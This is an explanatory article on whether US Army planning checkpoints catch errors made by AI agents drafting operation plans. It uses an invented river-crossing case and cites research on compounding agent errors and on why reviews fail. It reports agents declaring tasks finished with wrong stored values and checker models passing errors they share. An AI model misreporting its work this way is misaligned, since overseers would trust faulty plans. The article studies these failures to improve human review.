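# Do military planning checkpoints stop errors made by AI agents?

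## The planning process, its checkpoints and the agents now used in it

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an operation order, the document that subordinate units act on. The headquarters staff does most of the work, with officers for intelligence, operations, artillery, engineering, supply and other functions each contributing a part, and the commander makes the decisions. The process has several checkpoints, at which people test the plan, approve it, or confirm that the units receiving it have understood it.

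The Army designed these checkpoints around human mistakes, such as a tired officer misreading a table or a subordinate hearing the order he expected to hear. Agents now produce parts of the plans. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that uses documents and tools to carry out several planning tasks in sequence, then passes its products on. An early error can therefore carry into several later products before an officer looks at any of them, and it is an open question whether checkpoints designed for people would stop it.

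The governing manual is Field Manual (FM) 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*. The Army rescinded an earlier FM 5-0 in 2012. In May 2022 it reused the number for a manual devoted to planning and moved the MDMP into it from FM 6-0, as Stenson reported in *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs* (2022). The May 2022 edition of FM 6-0 covers only the command and control system: people, processes, network and command posts. *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026), a paper on how division staffs plan during large-scale combat, cites the current edition of FM 5-0, which dates from November 2024. All seven steps of the MDMP already appeared, along with three warning orders, on the cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*.

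### The seven steps and what each hands on

A course of action (COA) is one possible way to accomplish the mission, developed in enough detail for the staff to test it and compare it with others. The term appears in the names of four of the seven steps. The table lists the steps in the order used by the U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a December 2020 guide for battalion, brigade and division staffs, and adds where each checkpoint falls.

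| Step | Main product handed on | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | Planning timeline, initial guidance, first warning order | Quick confirmation brief within the staff (optional) |
| 2. Mission analysis | Tasks, facts and assumptions; mission statement; commander's intent; second warning order | Mission analysis brief |
| 3. COA development | One or more COAs, each as a sketch and a narrative | Commander's review of the COAs |
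| 4. COA analysis | Refined COAs and a timetable of who does what | Wargaming |
| 5. COA comparison | A recommended COA | |
| 6. COA approval | The approved COA, third warning order | Decision brief |
| 7. Orders production | The operation order and its annexes | Review before publication |
| After the order | Subordinate units' own plans | Confirmation brief, backbrief, rehearsal |

Receipt of mission determines which documents everyone works from afterwards. The staff gathers the higher headquarters' order, maps and terrain products, intelligence assessments and standing procedures. Each section also updates its running estimate, a record of the facts and assumptions in its field. The step ends with a warning order, a preliminary notice that lets subordinate units start planning before the full order is ready. At a minimum, it gives them the type of operation, the general location, an initial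 timeline and any movement that must start immediately.

Mission analysis produces most of what planners take for granted in later steps. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015), a handbook for junior leaders, divides this step into eighteen parts. The staff reads the higher order, studies the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and lists the unit's tasks. These include specified tasks, which are stated in the order, and implied tasks, which are unstated but necessary for the specified ones to succeed. The staff then records its facts and assumptions. An assumption is something the staff treats as true for the moment so that planning can continue. Meanwhile, the commander does his own analysis, which gives him a basis for judging the staff's work quickly. At the end, he issues his intent (the purpose of the operation, its key tasks and the end state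 he wants), and the headquarters sends a second warning order.

The staff then develops its COAs and wargames them. The main written result is a synchronization matrix, a table with time along one side and units or functions along the other. Harrell describes how a division's planners first fill it in day by day, and how a second team then refines it into an execution matrix in blocks of two or four hours. Because the second table is built from the first, errors in the daily plan can carry over into the hourly one.

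In course of action (COA) comparison, the staff scores the remaining candidates against criteria it set during mission analysis. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) contained errors in how to weight those criteria, which the Army corrected in April 2016. Before then, a staff that checked its scoring against the manual would not have detected these errors.

The commander then chooses a course of action, a third warning order goes out, and the sections write the operation order. The order has a base text and annexes, and different sections draft different annexes, often at the same time.

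Staffs generally take the steps in sequence, but the U.S. Army guide allows them to go back to an earlier one when they learn something new. A staff that discovers a bad fact during step 4 can therefore return to step 2 to correct it. The Marine Corps uses a similar method with different numbering. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the wargame as step three, which the staff ends with a brief.

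### The checkpoints

Four of the main checkpoints involve a briefing and are easy to confuse. They differ in who speaks and in whether the order already exists.

At the mission analysis brief, the staff presents its understanding of the mission, including the tasks, facts and assumptions it has identified. The commander issues his intent and planning guidance based on this brief.

Wargaming here means that the staff plays through a course of action (COA) as a sequence of friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction. This shows whether the COA is workable in time and space against an opponent who fights back.

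In the decision brief, the staff presents to the commander, who approves, changes or rejects a course of action (COA). The approved version becomes the basis of the order.

Right after receiving the order, a subordinate gives the commander a confirmation brief, stating the commander's intent, his own task and how it fits with other units' tasks. The commander compares this with what he meant.

A backbrief comes later, once the subordinate has had time to plan. He explains how he will accomplish his mission, so the commander can judge the plan as well as the subordinate's understanding of the order.

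In a rehearsal, the people who will carry out the key actions of an operation practice them before execution. The rehearsal is the last checkpoint, and usually the first at which several units work through the same sequence of events together.

The U.S. Army guide also suggests a miniature confirmation brief at the start of planning. Within ten minutes of receiving the higher headquarters' order, each staff section takes a minute or two to describe the major tasks and constraints it has seen in the order, and the whole meeting lasts no more than ten minutes. The brief is optional, but it is the only checkpoint in the process that comes before the staff has based any work on its reading of the order.

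Under the usual rule, a headquarters keeps a third of the time between receiving a mission and executing it, and leaves the rest to its subordinates. A brigade staff with 72 hours before execution therefore has 24 for its own planning. By the guide's rule of thumb, the first three steps take half of that, which leaves 12 hours for the wargame, the comparison, the decision brief and writing the order. The subordinate battalions are already planning during those 24 hours, using the brigade's warning orders, and the first two of these go out before any wargame takes place. A mistake in mission analysis can therefore enter a battalion's plan before the brigade staff has tested its own.

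### A weakness the Army already knows

Army trainers worried about early planning mistakes well before language models came along. According to the foreword of the 2015 handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned, errors made early become "increasingly problematic as planning continues". The remark concerns staffs that are unfamiliar with the steps, and it is based on trainers' observations over about a decade, not on a count of errors. But experienced staffs can carry errors forward too, because a figure from step 2 goes into the COA, the COA's timings go into the matrix, and the matrix goes into the annexes.

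An error chain is an error in one product and the errors that later products inherit from it. The root error is the first error in the chain.

According to the same foreword, units short of time often leave steps out, and this often harms the mission. Similar complaints have continued. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) introduced a new handbook with the stated aim of reversing "negative MDMP trends" that trainers had seen in exercises. In January 2026 Harrell reported that divisions do no COA analysis at all in most of the large command-post exercises that the Army's trainers observe. A concept goes from the planning cell to publication without a wargame. The last step is little better. Sections put their files in a shared folder, and one planner compiles them, fills in some blanks and publishes the result. Harrell wants a senior officer to review each order before it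 goes out and planning teams to hand over face to face, partly because a team that did not write the plan tends to ask questions its authors have stopped asking.

These are trainers' impressions of divisions in exercises, again without a count, and a brigade preparing a single operation may well do better. Still, they suggest that any assessment of a checkpoint should first establish whether it takes place.

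Doctrine permits some of this thinning. When time is very short, the U.S. Army guide lets the commander order a single course of action, wargame it mentally and give it to the staff to refine. A commander who takes part in the planning can also choose a course of action without waiting for a detailed briefing. Both shortcuts are sensible for an experienced commander who has worked with the facts directly, but they are much less safe if the facts came from a draft that neither the commander nor the staff wrote.

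### What agents do today

The clearest recent example is COA-GPT, an experimental system from the Army Research Laboratory. In July 2026 it was part of Project Convergence Capstone 6, a two-week Army experiment at Fort Irwin in California. According to an Army release of 29 July on DVIDS, the US military's public media service, planners use the tool to generate and compare options, so it fits best in steps 3 to 5 of the MDMP. Leaders at several levels direct the agents by drawing on a shared map, which is meant to reduce the misunderstandings that arise when people describe their intent to a machine in words. The stated aim is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds.

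Amar Marathe, who manages the program, describes it as a tool for soldiers, not a replacement for them, which implies that the commander still gives the approvals. The release contains no figures for how often the system's plans are wrong or how often soldiers notice the errors. COA-GPT is still a testbed. The laboratory's researchers can swap its components without rebuilding it, which makes experiments easier, but results from one configuration may not hold for another. The laboratory's questions for later work include how generative AI changes a planning staff's duties and which skills planners will then need.

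Staff colleges have also built experimental agents and tried them in wargames and decision briefs. Other prototypes are meant for planning at the level of a theater, a whole region such as the Pacific. So far, agents have been used mainly in the steps where staffs read documents and draft new ones, and even there the Army is still working out how people and agents should divide the work.

### A river crossing with five errors

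The following case is invented so that particular errors can be followed from one checkpoint to the next. A brigade of several thousand soldiers, with tanks of about 70 tons, has orders from its division to cross a river at dawn by an existing road bridge, then hold the far bank so that a second brigade can pass through. The brigade has 72 hours. An agent reads the division's order and the attached reports, drafts the mission analysis and later drafts several annexes. These drafts contain five errors.

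One error is a false fact. For example, an engineer report lists the bridge's load limit as 50 tons, but the agent misreads the table and enters 80.

Another is the untested assumption that the fuel convoy will arrive on time. A staff can make this assumption as long as it treats it as one. In an example from the U.S. Army guide, a brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel, enough to maneuver for only 24 more hours, and its staff asks for another 400,000. The staff also sets a limit of advance, a line beyond which the brigade will not go, in case the fuel does not come in time. In the river-crossing plan, the agent writes the arrival time into the schedule as though someone had confirmed it, and the plan has no provision for a late convoy.

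The agent also misses an implied task, traffic control. The division's order does not mention it, but two battalions cannot feed onto one bridge unless somebody holds the columns back and releases them in turn. The agent lists only the tasks it finds in the text, so no unit is assigned to control traffic.

The mismatch appears during orders production. The operations annex has the lead tanks reaching the bridge at 0500, but the fires annex starts the smoke that should hide them at 0600. An officer who read only one of the annexes would have no reason to object.

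The last error is a misunderstanding, and a person makes it. The brigade commander's intent is to hold the far bank for the brigade behind. One of his battalion commanders takes the far bank to be a starting line and plans to push on to a town several miles beyond it, which would leave the bridge thinly defended. (An agent that drafted the battalion's plan from the brigade's order could make the same mistake.)

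The errors enter at different points. The load limit, fuel and missing-task errors enter during mission analysis, so they are present at every later checkpoint. The conflicting times first appear in the annexes, which are written after the wargame and the decision brief. The misreading of the intent occurs at another headquarters, after its commander receives the order.

The load limit leads to the longest chain of dependent decisions. Because the figure is 80 tons, the second warning order names the bridge as the crossing point for tanks, and one battalion starts planning to put its tank company in front. The COA with tanks in the lead wins the comparison because it looks fastest. The synchronization matrix allots the tanks forty minutes on the bridge, the movement table in the order repeats that figure, and nobody asks the division for a floating bridge because nobody sees a need for one.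 By the end of the first day, the number 80 may appear in only two or three documents, while a dozen others depend on it without mentioning it.

### Reset and ratification

Suppose that during the wargame the engineer officer opens the original report and sees 50 tons. Correcting his own estimate takes him a minute. The staff then has to find another way to get tanks across in the COA, update the times in the matrix, ask the division for a floating bridge, and tell the battalions that the warning order they have been planning from is wrong. If all of this happens, the check has been a reset, meaning that a root error was found and corrected in every product that depends on it. If the engineer corrects only his slide, the battalion will still have its tanks at the head of the column because the warning order hasn't changed.

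Suppose that nobody opens the engineer report. The commander receives a clear decision brief on a COA whose timings all agree because they derive from the same wrong figure, and he approves it. This is ratification, the approval of a product with its errors intact, after which later users treat it as verified. Any officer might have asked where the 80 tons came from when it was an entry in a draft. Now that it is part of the approved plan, a battalion staff that finds it in the order has good reason to assume that the brigade's engineers checked it. The approval makes anyone less likely to go back to the engineer report, even though it added no evidence about the bridge.

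## What a check must do to break a chain of errors

Even an accurate agent will produce many flawed plans if the plans are long enough. Suppose drafting a plan takes n steps, each with the same probability p of introducing an error. If a mistake at one step does not affect the chance of a mistake at any other, the chance of an error-free plan is (1 − p)^n.

The river-crossing plan could easily take 40 steps, such as reading a figure from the bridge table, listing a task or timing a column. If the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, about one plan in three will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%).

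Checks reduce the chance of a flawed plan. A check's detection rate, d, is the share of the errors present that it finds. An error gets past one check with probability 1 − d, and past k independent checks with probability (1 − d)^k. Four independent checks that each find 60% of errors together miss 0.4^4 of them, or about 2.6%. This lowers the chance of a flawed plan from 33% to about 1%.

The figures are illustrative and do not describe any real staff or agent. They also assume that every error precedes all four checks and that the staff repairs every error it detects. Neither assumption holds for the river crossing. The conflicting times for the tanks and the smoke arise too late for the wargame or the decision brief to catch them, so the position of a check matters as well as its detection rate. An engineer who corrects only his own slide detects the wrong load limit but does not repair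 the plan.

### Errors that no check sees

The calculation depends even more on the assumption that the checks are independent. A check cannot catch a shared-source error, which is an error in material that both the plan and the check rely on. If a fraction s of all errors are of this kind, the share of all errors that gets past k checks is s + (1 − s)(1 − d)^k. With s at 30% and the same four checks, about 32% of errors get through (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.026), and the plan is now flawed about 12% of the time.

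| Number of checks, each finding 60% of the errors it can see | Flawed plans if every error is visible | Flawed plans if 30% are shared-source errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% |
| One | 15% | 21% |
| Two | 6% | 15% |
| Four | 1% | 12% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0% | Stays above 11% |

A staff in the right-hand column gains almost nothing from a fifth briefing. If it instead halved the proportion of shared-source errors, from 30% to 15%, its four existing checks would reduce flawed plans to about 7%.

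Whether an error counts as shared-source depends on both the error and the check. The agent's 80-ton load limit for the bridge is in the mission analysis. A wargame that takes its load limits from the mission analysis cannot expose the error, but an engineer who opens the original report can. If the report itself were wrong, somebody would have to inspect the bridge.

The enemy's expected behavior is harder to check. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for automating the planning process and describes how errors can spread from the staff's study of terrain and enemy. If that study is imprecise, the predicted enemy courses of action are inaccurate, and the maneuver plan that answers them may fail. The paper gives this as a reason for care but does not measure how often it happens. A wargame may not expose the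 error if the officer playing the enemy draws his moves from the same study, because he will attack where the plan expects him to.

Checks may also miss many of the same errors even when each has some chance of catching every error. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each check finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each check finds 30%. The average detection rate is still 60%, but four checks miss about 12% of errors, rather than the 2.6% they would miss if each had a 60% chance of catching any error. This is because the errors that escape the first check are mostly hard ones, which the later checks are also likely to miss. The average detection rate alone therefore overstates how well a series of checks works.

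### Four conditions for a reset

For a check to reset an error chain, four conditions have to hold:

1. The error is visible at the check.
2. Someone notices it.
3. Someone traces it to the root.
4. The staff corrects every product that depends on it.

The probabilities multiply. If each condition holds 80% of the time when the ones before it have held, the check achieves a reset only 41% of the time. Reaching 60% would require each condition to hold about 88% of the time.

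**Visibility.** The people at a check can detect an error only by comparing the plan with something that would give a different result if the plan were right. Comparing the movement table with the synchronization matrix doesn't expose the error, because both base their crossing time on the 80 tons. The missing traffic-control task is even harder to detect. The agent's task list matches the division's order perfectly because the order never mentions the task. An officer needs another reference, such as his own experience of getting two battalions onto one bridge. To catch misreadings of the higher order, the handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned suggests using liaison officers who know the higher headquarters' plan and formal requests for information.

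**Noticing.** Anyone who lays the two annexes side by side can see the conflicting times. The check still fails if each section reads only its own annex, or if an officer reads both at midnight and sees nothing odd. Measuring how often people notice such conflicts in machine-made plans would require experiments on people. Agents have a poor record of checking their own work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software repair, computer use and scientific data analysis, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who read only the end would have seen no sign of trouble.

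A check must **trace** an error to its source. Suppose a battalion engineer objects at the rehearsal that the lead tanks look too heavy for the bridge, and the brigade moves them to the back of the column, behind lighter vehicles. That settles the objection, but the 80-ton figure is still in the plan and the tanks will still cross the bridge. Tracing fails easily because the errors people see are often consequences of other errors. Rahman and colleagues used language models to sort 6,967 mistakes into new ones and ones that followed from an earlier mistake. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest group, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning errors.

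Language models are not yet much help in finding the first error in a run. Rahman and colleagues tested six of them on this task, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best results were 26.8% in software repair and 32.3% in computer use. Models do worse on longer runs, and finding the first error suffers more than judging single steps. On the longest quarter of the runs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge each step of an agent's work, accuracy at finding the first error fell by 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points, while accuracy at judging steps fell by 3.8 to 13.49.

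Training a model to find errors seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labeled runs, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger general models. When they used it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer-terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. Choosing a good attempt is also easier than repairing a bad one. A military version of Scout would need a collection of plans in which somebody had already marked where each went wrong.

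Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, because the failure had built up gradually. If a plan goes wrong this way, a staff that tries to trace the problem to its root may settle on an error that explains only part of it.

**Correction.** Finding the incorrect 80-ton figure is little use if the staff cannot find what depends on it. A text search for "80" misses every product that depends on the figure without mentioning it. To correct those, the staff must know which facts each product was based on, and most planning documents do not record this.

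Agents that notice more of their mistakes don't necessarily correct more of them. The software agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time, because they could use tests to find the fault and confirm the repair. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of their tasks, since they got much less feedback from their surroundings. A staff has no equivalent of a software test for most of its plan. An officer can be right that something is wrong with the crossing and still have no quick way to confirm that his repair has worked.

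Incomplete repair also means that checks remove fewer errors than the earlier calculation assumed. If every error is visible but the staff fully repairs only half of those it finds, each check removes 30% of errors instead of 60%. Even if later checks get a fresh chance to catch the unrepaired errors, about 24% of errors get past all four checks, and the plan is flawed about 9% of the time instead of 1%.

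### How a correction can leave the stored plan wrong

Correcting an agent's error is complicated because its work exists in two places. One is its history, the running text of instructions, actions and replies that it reads before each new step. The other is whatever it has stored, such as files, database entries or a synchronization matrix. Nothing ensures that the two match. Human staffs have a milder form of this problem.

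Suppose the engineer types that the bridge holds only 50 tons. The agent acknowledges this and rewrites its summary. The history now contains the right figure, but the file another agent will use to draft the movement annex still lists 80 tons. The problem may get worse when the software condenses a long history or when one agent hands over to another. If the condensed version records that the agent has corrected the load limit, the next agent has no reason to open the file.

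Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this situation in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. Their agents looked up values with tools and entered them in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues. The researchers stopped the work at 319 points where an agent had stored a wrong value. They edited the history but left the stored value unchanged, then had a different model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, continue the work. They scored that model on the next few entries that were still wrong or empty, usually including the one with the error.

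With the history unchanged, the new model got 50% of those entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value originally, the score fell to 44%. When they kept the error but added a note that named the mistake and gave the correct value, the score rose to 66%. With a note of the same length but no useful content, the score was 51%.

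The model had the correct value in both edited versions, so the value's presence cannot explain the difference. The model may treat the history as a list of what remains to be done and not go back to an entry that looks finished. This explanation fits only part of the result, because the tidied history did more harm to the other entries combined than to the falsified one. Pakhomov and colleagues say they lack a mechanism for that.

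In a second experiment, the researchers also varied the stored data. Agents worked on everyday tasks in simulated applications, and after one attempted database change, the researchers set the confirmation message to report success or failure, whether or not the change had taken place. When it had not, agents completed 45% of tasks after a true failure message and 28% after a false success message. When it had, they completed 49% after a true success message and 38% after a false failure message. In tasks where the change added a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it a second time in 51% of runs after a false failure message, against about 4% after a true success message. A planning agent that received a false failure message might similarly request a second floating bridge.

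One limit of the experiments is that the truthful note came as a message from the user, while the tidied version appeared as the agent's own action, so some of the difference may reflect who seemed to be speaking. The note also supplied the right answer, which a reviewer often does not have. When the researchers flagged the wrong value without giving a replacement, they found no clear effect. Most of the note's benefit was in the entry it named.

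The engineer should change the stored figure, leave a visible record that it used to be 80, and name the products that still need work. He should not treat the agent's confirmation messages as evidence that the plan is right. In 393 of the 1,074 grid tasks that agents had declared finished, the system had accurately confirmed that a value was stored, but the value was wrong.

### Whether agents' errors accumulate

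The formula (1 − p)^n treats each step as a fresh draw with the same odds. Recent evidence contradicts this. From the step labels in their agent runs, Rahman and colleagues calculated how often a step is wrong after a correct step and after a wrong one:

| Type of task | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% |

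These runs came from several families of models, including Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. After a first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so most late mistakes stemmed from earlier ones.

The jump from 3% to 40% could mean that one mistake causes the next, or that a hard stretch of a task produces several mistakes in a row. Either way, the steps are not independent, so the formula gives the chance of an error-free plan only if p means the chance of an error after a correct step. If p is 3.0%, 40 steps in a row would have no errors about 30% of the time, and if p is 5.3%, about 11% of the time. These values of p come from software repair, not planning, so they can't predict how an agent would perform in a brigade, but they do suggest that a 1% error rate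 is optimistic.

Because errors cluster, a flawed plan tends to contain several related errors rather than a single one. This gives a reviewer more chances to notice that something is wrong, but also more symptoms to mistake for the root cause.

An earlier experiment shows that a model's own mistakes can cause further ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task required no planning, and nearly all the models got the first addition right. Yet within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the initial test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the history. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less vulnerable.

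Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning before each answer did not prevent this. The Qwen3 reasoning models, trained to reason through reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful answers), avoided it. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is compatible with the clustering that Rahman and colleagues found a year later, because the two groups counted different errors. Sinha and colleagues counted only new errors, marking each addition as right or wrong regardless of whether the starting total was right. Rahman and colleagues also counted mistakes that followed from earlier ones. A reasoning model may well add no new mistakes after a history of wrong answers and still correctly calculate a crossing time from a wrong load limit of 80 tons. Such inherited mistakes are the more serious problem for a chain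 of planning products.

Sinha and colleagues also rearranged the formula to estimate how long a task a model can complete. If p is now the accuracy of a single step, a model has probability s of completing roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps without error. At 99% accuracy, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 690. Small gains in accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks. The derivation assumes that steps are independent and that the model doesn't correct itself. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, because in their own experiment accuracy fell as the task went on.

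Asking the agent to check itself is a weak remedy. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at each turn, one family of models improved early on but then ran out of room for text. The reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made mistakes in the verification. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports similar earlier research, which found that self-correction without an outside check does not reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse.

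Steps also differ in difficulty. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decision points in long tasks and found that errors concentrate on decisions whose effects appear late. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest made little difference. It changed the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by −0.2 points and its sibling GPT-5.6 Luna by +2.2, apparently because the evidence needed to settle such decisions appears only later in the task. Mission analysis involves many such decisions. For example, whether to treat the fuel convoy's arrival as a fact looks like a matter of wording on the first day and becomes important only when the convoy is late.

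If the average error rate stays about the same, making some steps more error-prone than others has little effect on the chance of an error-free plan. Suppose 39 steps have an error rate of 0.5% and one hard step has an error rate of 20%. The average is still about 1%, and the chance of an error-free plan is 66%, compared with 67% if all 40 steps had a 1% error rate. But about half of the errors come from the hard step. A staff that knows which step it is can catch more errors by checking it thoroughly than by checking all 40 lightly.

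### Voting at each step

An alternative is to stop errors before they enter the plan. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They used 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes just over a million moves. Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, was given only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned one move. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these often came from faulty reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

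If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is one rival wrong answer, the probability that the right answer is first to lead by k votes is 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99% accuracy and a required lead of three, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

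But voting strengthens whatever tendency the model already has. Suppose the bridge table has a confusing layout and the model reads it correctly only 40% of the time. A vote that requires a lead of three would then be right only 23% of the time. The staff would be more likely to get a wrong answer than with a single reading, and the majority behind it would reassure them.

Even in the puzzle, some errors were not independent. If they all had been, Meyerson and colleagues would have expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened on many more moves when their system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer removed some of these joint errors, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers could not say why a few positions were so much harder than others that looked the same.

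Planning lacks most of what made the puzzle easy to check. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every move had one right answer, and the current position contained all the information the model needed. They leave creating plans and strategies to future work. Voting might well suit planning steps that resemble puzzle moves, such as reading a load limit from a table or adding up march times. But it can fail to catch a missing task, such as traffic control, because every voter can leave out the same one.

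### When different models make the same mistake

If one model tends to repeat its own errors, a staff might use a second model from another company as the checker. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

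Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. One pair, from Google and a firm called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark other models' answers. The marker tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was strongest when the two models were related.

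These findings allow a rough estimate of the shared-source fraction. Suppose the checking model is wrong on half of the items the drafting model gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It would then pass 30% of the drafter's errors, and asking it again would not help. The one-half is invented, and multiple-choice questions raise agreement because they offer so few wrong answers. In free text, two models could misread the bridge table as 80 and 60, and the disagreement would alert somebody.

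Kim and colleagues studied models from mid-2025 or earlier. Agreement on errors rose with accuracy, so today's stronger models may share more of their mistakes, but that is an extrapolation. A second model is still useful for catching slips that only one of the two makes. For the load limit, it would help most if it worked from the original engineer report before seeing the agent's figure of 80.

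## Course-of-action wargaming

A wargame gives the staff its first chance to see how a course of action (COA) fares against an opponent. Until then, officers have mostly compared the COA with their own documents. In the wargame, one officer, usually from the intelligence section, plays the enemy and tries to defeat the COA.

According to the U.S. Army staff guide, the simplest wargame is a conversation among a few key leaders and the most sophisticated is a computer simulation. Usually, officers gather around a map and a recorder writes down the results.

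### How a staff plays a course of action

The players start from existing documents. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists the commander's guidance for the game, his evaluation criteria, the intelligence section's products and some planning tools. An article in Small Wars Journal, an online military publication, gives the order of work from an older Army manual. The staff gathers its tools and lists the friendly forces, its assumptions, and the critical events and decision points before choosing a method of play and a way to record the results. The players therefore have a list of assumptions to use in the game, but no step requires anyone to test them.

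Time limits how much a staff can wargame. For a moderately trained staff, the U.S. Army guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to describe the starting positions, the same for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. Three hours is enough for four or five turns of a single COA. The brigade in the river-crossing example has 12 hours for the wargame and everything that follows it, so it could play its two best COAs for a few turns each.

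Staffs commonly divide up the operation in one of three ways. In the belt method, they split the area into strips across its whole width and play everything that happens in one strip before moving to the next. In the avenue-in-depth method, they follow one route from start to finish, usually that of the main effort. In the box method, they play only a small critical area, such as a crossing site, in detail. The choice affects which errors they can find. For example, a staff that follows only the lead battalion's route may never notice a second battalion waiting for the same bridge, and one that plays only the bridge will not look at the road the fuel convoy has to use.

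Each turn consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction. In the river crossing, the operations officer might announce that the lead tanks reach the bridge at 0500, with the second battalion close behind. The officer playing the enemy responds with artillery fire on the bridge and a counterattack on the far bank. The staff then looks for a counter, such as holding its own artillery ready to fire on the enemy guns. In the Marine Corps version, players also describe how civilians react, for example by fleeing over the same bridge. During the counteraction, the players note what extra units or supplies they need and change the COA.

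Somebody must then decide how many tanks got across, how long it took and what each side lost. This is called adjudication, and *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes how its methods developed. In the 1820s, umpires of the Prussian Kriegsspiel settled moves with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow for real operations. Handbooks still distinguish rigid adjudication, in which fixed rules and data determine the result, from free adjudication, in which the umpire decides from experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce a result that the lead umpire may overrule.

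Army staffs have no standard rules for these wargames. A U.S. Army article on the gap in COA analysis describes ad hoc systems that depend on whether a staff member happens to be interested in wargames. When developing the COA, staffs do use a table of historical force ratios, which suggests three to one for a deliberate attack and 2.5 to one for a hasty one. But the U.S. Army guide calls such comparisons "subjective at best", because morale, leadership and the state of the equipment are hard to gauge. The Dupuy Institute similarly complains that U.S. doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, although these estimates strongly influence who wins a wargame.

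The recorder enters the results in the synchronization matrix, and the staff lists the decision points with the conditions that trigger each one. Bies (2024), in *Defining Conditions for Success*, points out that sketch notes, a common form of record, deal almost entirely with movement and leave out much of what supply, engineering and artillery have to prepare. Even a complete entry can mislead. In one exercise, a battalion's battle captain and mortar platoon leader separately wrote down what "in position, ready to fire" meant. Their answers differed, and neither mentioned ammunition or whether the airspace was clear.

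### What the game tests and what it takes as given

A wargame is good at finding problems of timing and resources. Bies gives the example of a staff that wargamed an attack through a minefield. The armored vehicle that clears the lane carries an explosive line charge, and the crew has to test its firing circuit beforehand. When the staff reached the minefield in the game, they saw that the crew couldn't run the test once the attack had begun, so they made the test a condition for starting. Each part of the plan had looked fine on its own, and the problem appeared only when the staff played the parts in order.

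The game also tests whether the plan still works when the enemy responds. But the players take the facts, the assumptions and the data on both forces as given, because they could not play without them. This determines which of the five errors in the river-crossing plan they can find.

| Error | Can the wargame expose it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Load limit of 80 tons instead of 50 | Rarely | The players take the figure from the mission analysis, unless an engineer opens the original report |
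| Fuel convoy treated as certain | Sometimes | It shows up if a turn outlasts the fuel on hand or the enemy cuts the road |
| No unit assigned to traffic control | Usually, if they play the bridge in detail | Two battalions arrive in the same turn and somebody asks who goes first |
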